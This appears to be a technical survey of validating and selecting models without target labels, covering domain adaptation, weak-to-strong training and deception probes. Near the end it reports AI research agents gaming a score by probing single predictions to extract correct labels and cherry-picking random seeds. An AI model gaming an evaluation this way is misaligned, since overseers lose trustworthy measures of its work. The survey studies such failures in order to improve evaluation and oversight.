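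Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, divide the validation set in two. They use one part to retrain the last layer, with equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class, since examples from rare groups tend to have high loss. They split each class in the other part into two environments, using an ERM model's predictions to make the environments differ as much as possible in how the model's features relate to the label. They then select hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst environment. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of rare-group examples differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the two environments of a class.

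The environments do not have to match the true groups for this to work. In the invented example above, suppose one environment in each class contains 30% rare examples. The first model would score 85.9% there and the second 91.3%, so the rule would pick the second model, which worst-class accuracy would not. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe their worst-group accuracy without group labels as near-optimal on benchmarks with spurious correlations. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, where they attribute the difficulty to rare attributes or rare classes, they highlight a version that selects with true group labels.

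Inferred groups may even have an advantage when the developer doesn't know every spurious feature. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two such features, the colour and the style of an added picture, and provided group labels only for style. Methods that relied less on these labels were better at reducing dependence on both features. A selector that measures worst-group accuracy only for known groups can choose a model that relies on an unlabelled feature.

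In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) train a small classifier with help from a vision–language model, which processes images and text together. The vision–language model ranks the parts of each training image by their relevance to the task. They keep the most relevant part, replace the others with parts of another image and leave the label unchanged. For their method and its 14 rivals, they select models by balanced accuracy plus macro F1 on the validation set. Both scores, as usually defined, need only class labels. In Yang and colleagues' test, models selected by balanced accuracy alone scored 2.7 points lower on average than those selected by the oracle.

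The new method's worst-group accuracy averaged 65.3% over four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training on the same image parts. On CelebA alone, the new method reached 60.9% and DFR reached 84.1%. DFR had group information there because Feng and colleagues used the vision–language model to label each image's environment.

These automatic labels were nearly as useful for training as true ones. The best of the five rival methods that use such labels averaged 62.5% worst-group accuracy with true labels and 61.3% with labels from the best of five vision–language models. When half of the labels were wrong, the five methods lost between 3.6 and 18.6 points. A developer could presumably also use automatic labels to measure worst-group accuracy on a validation set, but would first have to specify which attribute the model should label.

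## Domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data guide the choice

Group labels help with a shift that someone has already identified. In domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled slides from the new hospital and can see which kinds of slide are common there and what each candidate model predicts for them, but not which predictions are correct. A validator has to estimate each model's accuracy on these slides from its errors on labelled source data or from patterns in its target predictions.

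### Importance weighting

Suppose that 90% of the slides at the training hospitals come from an old scanner and 10% from a new one, while the new hospital uses each scanner for half of its slides. Two models have these error rates:

| Model | Old scanner | New scanner | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 12.5% |

Source validation picks model A, which makes almost twice as many errors as B at the new hospital.

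Importance weighting corrects this by counting each source example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

Let r(x) be a model's expected loss on input x. Then

Σ p_source(x) × w(x) × r(x) = Σ p_target(x) × r(x),

because p_source(x) cancels. The left side is the average weighted loss on source data, which the developer can estimate with source labels. The right side is the target risk, the expected loss on the target. In the example, slides from the old scanner have a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and slides from the new one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Model A's weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, and model B's is 12.5%. The developer needs to know how common each scanner is at each place, but needs no diagnoses from the new hospital.

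The derivation uses the same r(x) on both sides, so the relation between input and label must be the same in both domains. A shift that changes p(x) but not p(y|x) is called covariate shift. Every kind of target input must also occur in the source data. If the new hospital had a third scanner that no training hospital used, no weighting could estimate the errors on that scanner's slides.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a tenth of the slides carry half the total weight. The mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the effective sample size is about 1/2.78, or 36%, of the original. With 400 labelled source slides, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of about 5 points, if the models' errors are independent on slides from the same scanner. The true difference is 10 points, so the developer would pick B about 97% of the time, but could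 not reliably choose between models that differ by 2 points.

### Deep Embedded Validation

Nobody can count how common each possible image is, as one can with two scanners. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights from the features that the candidate network computes. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), has four steps for each candidate:

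1. Compute the network's features for the source training images, the source validation images and the target images.
2. Train a small classifier to distinguish the features of source training images from those of target images.
3. Give each source validation image the weight (n_source/n_target) × P(target | features)/P(source | features), where n_source and n_target are the numbers of images used to train the classifier.
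4. Average the weighted losses and correct the average for chance variation in the weights.

If the scanner example has equally many slides from both domains, a slide from the new scanner comes from the target with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83%. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5, as before.

The correction in step 4 is a control variate, a standard way to reduce noise using a quantity whose true average is known. Here that quantity is the weight, whose expected value on source data is 1. With W for the weights and L for the weighted losses, the estimate is

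DEV risk = mean(L) + η × (mean(W) − 1), where η = −Cov(L, W)/Var(W).

Suppose that 48 of 400 validation slides come from the new scanner, rather than the expected 40. If model A errs on exactly 40% of these and 5% of the others, its uncorrected estimate is 26.4%, which is 3.9 points too high. The mean weight is 1.089 and η is −0.444, so the correction removes the 3.9 points. The correction is exact only because this example has just two kinds of slide.

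You and colleagues tested DEV on four combinations of dataset and adaptation method. These are the average target accuracies:

| Dataset and method | Source validation | DEV | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA (rendered to real images), MCD | 66.4% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Office-31 (office objects), CDAN | 82.6% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Digits, GTA | 85.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Office-31 with fewer classes in the target, PADA | 87.2% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

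DEV came within half a point of target selection each time. On VisDA, it scored 70.2% without the control variate. An older importance-weighting method, which computes its weights using a fixed, pretrained network, scored 54.7%, far below source validation. Kaichao You and colleagues explain that source and target images differ more in pretrained features than in adapted ones, which makes the weights unstable.

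Using adapted features also weakens the theory, because the derivation then requires that examples with the same features have the same expected loss in both domains. Many adaptation methods train the network to make source and target features indistinguishable, which can hide differences that affect the loss. If the two scanners' slides had indistinguishable features, every weight would be 1, and DEV would estimate model A's risk at the new hospital as 8.5% instead of 22.5%.

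### Scores based on target predictions

Other validators ignore source labels and assume that an accurate model makes confident predictions on target data. Let p_i be the model's predicted class probabilities for target example i. Their entropy is H(p_i) = −Σ_c p_ic log p_ic, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class. The entropy validator picks the model with the lowest average,

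Entropy = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i).

A model can achieve this by confidently putting every example in the same class. InfoMax therefore also rewards models whose predictions are spread over the classes, and picks the highest value of

InfoMax = H( (1/N) Σ_i p_i ) − (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i).

Four invented models on a target with equally many tumour and healthy slides illustrate what each score can miss (with natural logarithms):

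| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, fully confident | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Right on 90%, 90% confident | 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Calls every slide healthy, fully confident | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the two classes, fully confident | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The entropy validator ranks both bad models above the one with 90% accuracy. InfoMax gives a low score to the model that labels everything healthy, but it cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that is always wrong. It can also give correct predictions a lower score when classes are unequal. If only 10% of the slides at the new hospital show tumours, a perfect model has an InfoMax of 0.33, while a model that confidently labels half of the slides as tumours has 0.69 and is at most 60% accurate.

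The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, is also higher when predictions are confident and varied. ClassAMI groups the target features into clusters and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. Swapping the names of two classes would change neither score.

Ensemble agreement compares the candidates with one another. The selector averages the predicted probabilities of all the candidates for each target example and takes the most probable class as a substitute label:

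ỹ_j = the class c with the highest average p_jc over all candidates.

It then picks the candidate whose predictions match these substitute labels most often. This works if the candidates make different mistakes, because averaging then cancels many of them. Mistakes that most candidates share remain in the labels, and candidates that avoid them score lower. In the hospital calculation where the stain's relation to the diagnosis reverses (b = −0.5), a stain-only model is 31% accurate and a tissue-only model is 84% accurate. If most candidates follow the stain with equal confidence, their averaged prediction does too. The stain-only model then matches that prediction on every slide, and the tissue-only model matches it on 37%.

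### How much accuracy the validators lose

Researchers in domain adaptation have mostly used target labels to choose hyperparameters. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 conference papers. Of the 35 with official code, 33 used target labels for selection, at least in part. Six papers claimed to use DEV or one of two older label-free methods, but the code for five of them used target labels instead, and the code for the sixth used entropy.

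Musgrave and colleagues then tested algorithms from 20 papers. To compare validators, they recorded scores and target accuracies at 1.36 million points during training, on 11 pairs of source and target. They let each validator choose the algorithm, hyperparameters and checkpoint together. Besides InfoMax and DEV, they tried soft neighbourhood density, which is high when the features of each target example are close to those of many others. Averaged over the 11 pairs, the selected models had these target accuracies:

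| Validator | All models | Only models with high source accuracy | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |

InfoMax lost about 14 points. DEV and soft neighbourhood density picked models that did no better than guessing. Soft neighbourhood density can give a high score to a useless network that produces nearly the same features for every image. DEV divides by the variance of the weights, so its scores can become arbitrarily large when that variance is tiny. In a pool this size, one such score is enough to determine which model is chosen.

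Discarding models with low source accuracy greatly improved DEV's results. Musgrave and colleagues set the threshold at 98% of the unadapted model's source accuracy, because the models with the best target accuracy averaged that level. Even the improved results therefore depend partly on target labels. The unadapted model, trained only on source data, averages 71.5% on the same 11 pairs, more than any of the validators achieved. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different target images, but a developer who relied on these validators might have done better not to adapt the model.

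The loss is also large compared with the differences between algorithms. Under target selection, the best algorithm beat DANN, an adaptation method from 2016, by 2.0 points on Office-31 and 4.1 on Office-Home. When the algorithm was fixed in advance, selecting with InfoMax lost 1.2 to 10.5 points on average, depending on the algorithm, and selecting with DEV lost 3.0 to 16.0.

DEV came within half a point of target selection in its original tests, probably because the candidates were all reasonable. On VisDA, You and colleagues chose among 25 configurations of one method, close to its usual settings. Musgrave and colleagues searched much more widely, and their pool included many failed runs, which a validator may not recognise even if it is good at choosing between sound models.

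### When source accuracy is the better validator

Musgrave and colleagues left source accuracy out of that comparison. They included it in a larger test, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), which compared it with seven other validators, in 35 variants altogether. They saved a million checkpoints from ten algorithms, with 100 configurations each, on 31 pairs of source and target domains. They then ranked the validators by how well their scores correlated with target accuracy, giving extra weight to the checkpoints that were highest on either measure.

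Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, including DANN, and on two of the datasets, Office-31 and Office-Home. ClassAMI was best for three algorithms (MCC, BNM and IM), and the nuclear norm was best for one (ATDOC). Compared with selecting on target results, using each algorithm's best validator lost an average of 1.7 to 2.7 points where that validator was a label-free score and 3.3 to 6.3 points where it was source accuracy.

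On DomainNet126, a dataset of photos, paintings, clip art and sketches, selecting by source accuracy meant choosing the unadapted model. DANN selected this way averaged 50.3% on the target, the same as before adaptation, compared with 57.2% under target selection. Every training run started from a network already trained on the source data, and adapting it usually lowered source accuracy, so source validation selected against adaptation just as it selects against a strong invariance penalty.

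ClassAMI did much better on DomainNet126. Paired with MCC, it averaged 60.9%, within a point of selection using target results and 10.6 points above the unadapted model. But when adapting from ordinary handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, the same pair reached only 49.9%, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted model. Musgrave and colleagues recommend ClassAMI for MCC, BNM and IM. They chose which validator to pair with each algorithm using target results from every dataset except the digits, so a developer with a new dataset should expect a larger loss of accuracy than their averages suggest.

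Ensemble agreement has done better in more recent comparisons. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports scores that are presumably points of accuracy lost against the best model, so lower is better. With photos as the source and sketches as the target, ensemble agreement scored 0.4 and source validation 0.5, while entropy and the nuclear norm scored 3.1 and DEV 4.6. On iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, ensemble agreement scored 0.9 and source validation 9.8.

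Some researchers now select their models without target labels, even when competing methods are selected with them. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its models by the nuclear norm and compares them with methods selected on target accuracy. It reports an average improvement of 12.4% over the best competing method on TerraIncognita. Selecting on target accuracy favours the competing methods, so it cannot explain the gain.

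### Validators on medical images

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended label-free selection to more types of data, focusing mainly on adaptation methods that do not use deep networks. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) studied deep networks for brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. They trained ten adaptation algorithms on 11 source-target pairs, producing over 80,000 checkpoints, and compared 13 validators.

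Selecting with target labels across all algorithms gave an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%. Using the best validator for each pair of domains gave 78.2%, but identifying that validator also required target labels. No validator was consistently reliable. On one pair of eye-image types, the nuclear norm's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, source loss had a correlation of 0.57 within a single algorithm, but the correlation fell to −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten checkpoints with the lowest source loss from each algorithm.

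Part of the 6-point gap is probably luck, because Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on the same target images that target selection used. Each test set in one of the brain-scan datasets has about 78 people, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and target selection takes the highest of 1,350 such scores. The chest X-ray datasets are much larger, so luck can explain little of the 10.6-point gap on one of those pairs.

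*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) combines validators with ensemble agreement. The method uses each of 13 validators to select one checkpoint from each algorithm. It then averages the predictions of all the selected checkpoints to give each target image a substitute label, and chooses the checkpoint that agrees best with these labels, counting each class equally.

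On seven pairs, the new rule averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator, DEV-N (a more stable version of DEV), and 90.8% for target selection. It beat every validator in the results table on five of the seven pairs, not the six stated in the paper's introduction. Agreement with the average of all checkpoints, without any nominations, gave 83.0%, so about half of the gain came from plain ensemble agreement.

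Deploying an ensemble is riskier than using one to pick a single model. In the larger benchmark, Xiong and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the nominated checkpoints and used the result directly. This gave 78.0% on average, about as good as the best validator for each pair. But on one pair of X-ray datasets it reached only 55.1%, close to guessing, while the best validator reached 74.9%.

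### A few target labels

Xiong et al. also tried labelling a few target images and selecting the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. When they labelled 25 brain scans and 5% of the images in the other datasets, average accuracy was 79.5%, higher than with the ensemble or the best validator. This figure is somewhat inflated because the labelled images were also used to measure accuracy, and 25 scans were roughly a quarter of a brain-scan test set. With five scans and 1% of the other images, accuracy was 74.8%, lower than with the best validator. You et al. and Musgrave et al. both raise the familiar objection that such labels would be better used for training.

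A developer who can afford a few labels can also choose which examples to label. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, do this with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If G is the model's loss on the unlabelled target set, the score of a candidate example x is approximately

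∇Gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the expected loss on the candidate over its possible labels, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. The example with the highest score should reduce the target loss most once someone has labelled it and added it to the training data.

This method chooses examples rather than models, so it does not replace a validator. Yao and colleagues also use it to decide which hyperparameters to try next, but each trial requires a measured validation result. When tuning for the target, that result would have to come from target labels or a validator. Like importance weighting, their target loss assumes that p(y|x) is the same in the target set and the training data.

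### When the relation between input and label changes

A validator can use only source data, target inputs and the candidate models. If two new hospitals had identical slides but opposite diagnoses, a model that was 90% accurate at one would be 10% accurate at the other, yet any validator would give it the same score at both. More unlabelled slides would not help. Any guarantee about target accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs.

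Importance weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in the source and target domains. This relation changes in Colored MNIST. Even with exact weights, the estimated target accuracy would be 74% for the colour classifier and 53% for the shape classifier, while the true figures are 10% and 75%.

Such changes can also come from measurement. In *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*, Ito, Tanji and colleagues (2026) classify quantum states that noise has distorted, where each label depends on the original ideal state. If the noise differs between source and target, the same observed state can come from different ideal states and so have different labels. Ito and colleagues still tune without target labels, because reliable ones are hard to obtain.

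Unlabelled data can sometimes show that a relation has changed without showing which one. In the hospital calculation, tumours raise both the tissue and stain measurements, so the two tend to be high together at the training hospitals. If the stain's relation to the diagnosis reverses at the new hospital, slides with high tissue measurements tend to have low stain measurements there, and the developer can see this without any diagnoses. But the measurements would have exactly the same distribution if the tissue's relation had reversed and the stain's had only weakened (a = −1 and b = 0.5 instead of a = 1 and b = −0.5). The tissue-only model would be 84% accurate in the first case and 16% accurate in the second. A pathologist may have good medical reasons to rule out a reversal in the tissue, but the undiagnosed slides don't provide any. With nine diagnosed slides from the new hospital, the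 developer could identify the correct case more than 99% of the time by checking whether the tissue-only model is right on most of them.

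## Weak-to-strong training, where correct labels are assumed to be missing

A pathologist can label a few slides from a new hospital, but for some tasks nobody may be able to supply correct labels. For example, people supervising a future AI system might have to judge a million lines of code that they cannot follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation by training a large language model on imperfect labels from a much smaller one, which stands in for the human supervisors.

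The shift here is in the labels. Training and test examples come from the same datasets, but the developer has only the small model's labels and wants a model that gives the correct ones.

### The performance gap recovered

For each task, Burns and colleagues do the following:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of the data. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half.
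3. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, as it is here, but would change it by 0.5 if the gap were only two points.

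The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On the language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5, but in reward modelling the PGR was usually about 0.1.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student can outperform its supervisor because it learned much about the task in pretraining. But the training loss rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

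When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. No example had been repeated by then, so memorising individual examples cannot explain the fall. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

Burns and colleagues measured how much they could gain by stopping at the step with the best accuracy on correct test labels:

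| Task | Stopping rule in the main experiments | PGR gained by stopping on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Accuracy on held-out weak labels, within two epochs | 0.15 over the end of training, 0.10 over stopping on weak labels |
| Reward modelling | None, one epoch | About 0.05 over the end of training |
| Chess puzzles | None, five epochs | Not reported |

They call this kind of stopping "cheating" and say that it "does not constitute a valid method". They also warn that noise may slightly inflate the best accuracies. In reward modelling, they combined this stopping with extra fine-tuning on the text of the conversations and reached a PGR of 0.3 to 0.4, which they again attribute partly to "cheating".

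### What held-out weak labels can detect

The two gains on the language datasets imply that stopping on weak labels added roughly 0.05 to the PGR, about a third of what stopping on correct labels added. An invented example shows why weak labels are a poor guide. The supervisor is right on 70% of examples, each example has two possible labels, and the ceiling is 90%:

| Checkpoint | Student right where supervisor is right | Student right where supervisor is wrong | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy | PGR |
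|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 40% | 74% | 68% | −0.10 |
| Middle | 95% | 45% | 83% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Late | 100% | 20% | 94% | 76% | 0.30 |

The middle checkpoint is the most accurate, but validation on weak labels picks the late one, because the student is marked wrong whenever it corrects a mistake by the supervisor. Weak labels may still help detect when a student has memorised individual training examples, but not when it has learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors, since the held-out labels contain the same pattern.

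The best stopping time also depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with artificial ones at the same rate. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, which are easy to recognise, students learned them much faster than the supervisor's real errors. A developer without correct labels would not know which case applied. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They warn that future models may predict human mistakes much better than their students predicted a small model's.

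### A loss that makes stopping matter less

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce the imitation directly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding makes exactly half of each batch count as positive, which suits these datasets because Burns and colleagues had roughly balanced the classes beforehand. For unbalanced classes, they recommend estimating the proportion of positives from the weak labels.

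With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. It also made the stopping time less important. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct instead of weak labels to choose when to stop added about 0.15 to the PGR without the confidence loss, but only about 0.05 with it.

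### Later work on choosing without correct labels

Theoretical work supports early stopping but gives little help in choosing when to stop. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, when data are abundant, a student can outperform its supervisor if training stops early enough, but the stopping time depends on properties of the data distribution that a developer would have to know. The paper also notes that early stopping is not strictly required in its finite-sample setting. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), however, finds that in its framework brief training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, so even unlimited data would not guarantee that the student converges on the correct function.

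Another approach is to remove doubtful labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) first trains the student on examples where the weak model's answers are consistent, then has the student relabel the discarded questions and filters the new labels too. Stricter filtering gave more accurate labels. But the filtering threshold is a new hyperparameter, and measuring label accuracy at different thresholds requires correct labels.

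*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that chooses when to stop training without held-out data. It was designed for wrong labels in general, and a weak supervisor's errors may be harder to deal with because they follow patterns. Burns and colleagues tried a loss designed for noisy labels and found no improvement over the ordinary loss.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) selects hyperparameters for a related problem, estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right when only easy questions are available for validation. A model that gets nearly all of these right offers few examples of uncertainty, so the researchers create some with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) or by making the model unlearn material. They choose the dropout rate or amount of unlearning h by

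h* = the h that maximises Var(p̂),

where p̂ are the estimated probabilities on the easy questions. They report that this variance correlates well with performance. Like the entropy and InfoMax validators, however, it measures only how the predictions are spread, and not whether the uncertain answers are the wrong ones.

### Probes for deception and truth

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Its settings include the layer it reads and the strength of its regularisation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) chooses the regularisation by cross-validation within the training set, which is a form of source validation.

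Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten datasets that took no part in training them. They trained each probe on simple facts, with a prompt that told the model, Gemma 2 9B, to be either honest or deceptive. To choose the settings, they scored 2,000 probes on 150 labelled examples, 50 from each of three of the ten test datasets, and did not reuse these examples in the final test. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the layer only 2.7%. They settled on layer 20 and a regularisation strength of 1. These are the average results over the ten datasets:

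| Choice of prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.689 |
| Best on the labelled validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best for each test dataset, by its own labels | 0.797 |

About 70% of the gain over the default therefore depends on labels from the dataset in question. Natarajan and colleagues call the last row a "post-hoc oracle analysis". All these probes score far below probes trained on the same kind of data as the test datasets, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

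They conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes, partly because, on every dataset, at least one of 23 specialised prompt pairs beat the default. But if all 24 pairs were equally good on average, the default would come first on a given dataset only one time in 24. The probability that some other pair would beat it on all ten datasets would then be (23/24)¹⁰, or about 65%, if the datasets are independent. Their tests on synthetic data, where probes for a known type of deception often beat the default, are better evidence.

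Some of the oracle gain may be attainable without target labels. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. They took layer 15 from another study, where it had the best AUROC across domains, and fixed the regularisation strength at 10. They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most, and compared ways of choosing which components the probe may use:

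| What the probe uses | Reports about insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model was given only training examples with high and low values of each component and rated how likely that component was to generalise. Selecting components by these ratings closed 78% of the gap to selection with target labels on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On a third dataset, where the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, the choice of components made little difference. Yoo and Skapars call the result with target labels an upper bound, but their search added one component at a time, so it could have missed a better combination.

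Some probes are trained without labels but still need them for a final choice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that look for a direction in the activations separating true statements from false ones. Such a method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used labels to choose the end with the higher AUROC, which turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. They also chose the layer by how well one of these methods, contrast-consistent search, performed on a set of mathematics problems.

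When they changed these problems so that a character in the prompt endorsed one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Choosing the layer on the original problems may have inflated the original accuracies, but this cannot explain much of the fall. When they changed only the tense of a solution, most methods stayed within two points of their original accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, a failure like this could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

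### Upper bounds or usable methods

In the stopping experiment, a result tuned on correct labels is an upper bound because, apart from noise, no stopping rule can do better than the best checkpoint of a training run. It is not a sound estimate of what a supervisor would get by using the method, since a supervisor without correct labels would not know which checkpoint was best.

The second reading is more plausible for the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they tuned the hyperparameters only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model. A developer could tune on tasks people can check, then use the same settings on tasks they can't. The published medians include the eight tuning datasets, so they may be slightly too high. A larger uncertainty is whether human errors on tasks beyond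 human ability resemble a small model's errors on ordinary tasks. Burns and colleagues present their methods as proofs of concept, not practical solutions.

The distinction matters more when the search is larger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference data after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five days. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions any number of times and receive the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best one. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. Limiting submissions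 prevented this only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, makes its internal choices without correct labels. It picks the probe layer with the lowest training loss, and treats as "true" whichever end of the direction agrees with most of the weak labels. A supervisor could run it as it stands. But the agents found this design by following the PGR, which is calculated using correct labels, so its score isn't independent of those labels, just as the development results of Zaveri's frozen rule weren't independent of target labels.

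Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best had 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on programming. Wen and colleagues allowed only hyperparameter tuning on the new tasks, but even these figures may be higher than a supervisor could expect because of that tuning. In Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, they also tried a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. Its best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

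## Fair baselines and what a report should state

Many of the gains in earlier sections shrank or disappeared once the competing methods had the same information and the same amount of tuning. Researchers can guard against such false gains by reporting two baselines alongside a new method. A deployable baseline shows the accuracy a developer without target labels could expect. An optimistic baseline shows the accuracy the same trained models could have achieved if the developer had used target labels to choose among them.

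### A deployable baseline

The researcher first writes down what the deployer will have, such as diagnosed slides from three hospitals, undiagnosed slides from the new one and a network pretrained on ImageNet. Every later choice, including the search ranges, the stopping point and the selection rule, may use only this information. The same limit applies to ERM. If the new method needs additional information, ERM should get it too, in the form that helps it most. For example, if a method needs group labels to choose its hyperparameters, a fair baseline could also train on those labels.

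ERM needs a new hyperparameter search whenever the network, the data augmentation or the dataset version changes. An ERM result from an older paper may come from a smaller search or a weaker network. On CelebA, better tuning of ERM nearly eliminated Just Train Twice's lead over it.

Researchers should also try the same number of configurations for every method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true target accuracies of their configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher tries 100 configurations of one method and five of the other, then picks the best of each by target accuracy, the first method will appear to lead by about 1.35 points on average. If the researcher instead picks using source-based scores that correlate with target accuracy at 0.5, the false lead is still about 0.7 points.

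Methods that try the same number of configurations can still use different amounts of computing time. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe how unequal computing time misled them about Orcetra, their system for automatically finding a good model of tabular data. Orcetra beat two established systems on 57.1% of 513 datasets. Each system had a nominal 60 seconds per dataset, but Orcetra checked the clock only between candidates and used a median of 120 seconds, while the other two used 70 and 62. It also chose its best candidate by test score. Zhang and Zhao then enforced the time limit, gave each system an equal share of the machine and used a validation set to choose the best candidate. On the datasets they reran, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 percentage points of this fall to the selection rule and most of the rest to computing time.

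Selecting candidates on test data inflated Orcetra's accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard bound predicts. Much of the noise cancelled because all candidates were scored on the same test rows. Under a distribution shift, target labels also reveal real differences between configurations, which do not cancel.

The methods also have to use the same checkpoint policy, since every extra checkpoint is another candidate. If a method has more hyperparameters than ERM, its search should include the setting that turns it into ERM. A second comparison with a larger budget for both methods can show whether the first search was too small.

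### An optimistic baseline

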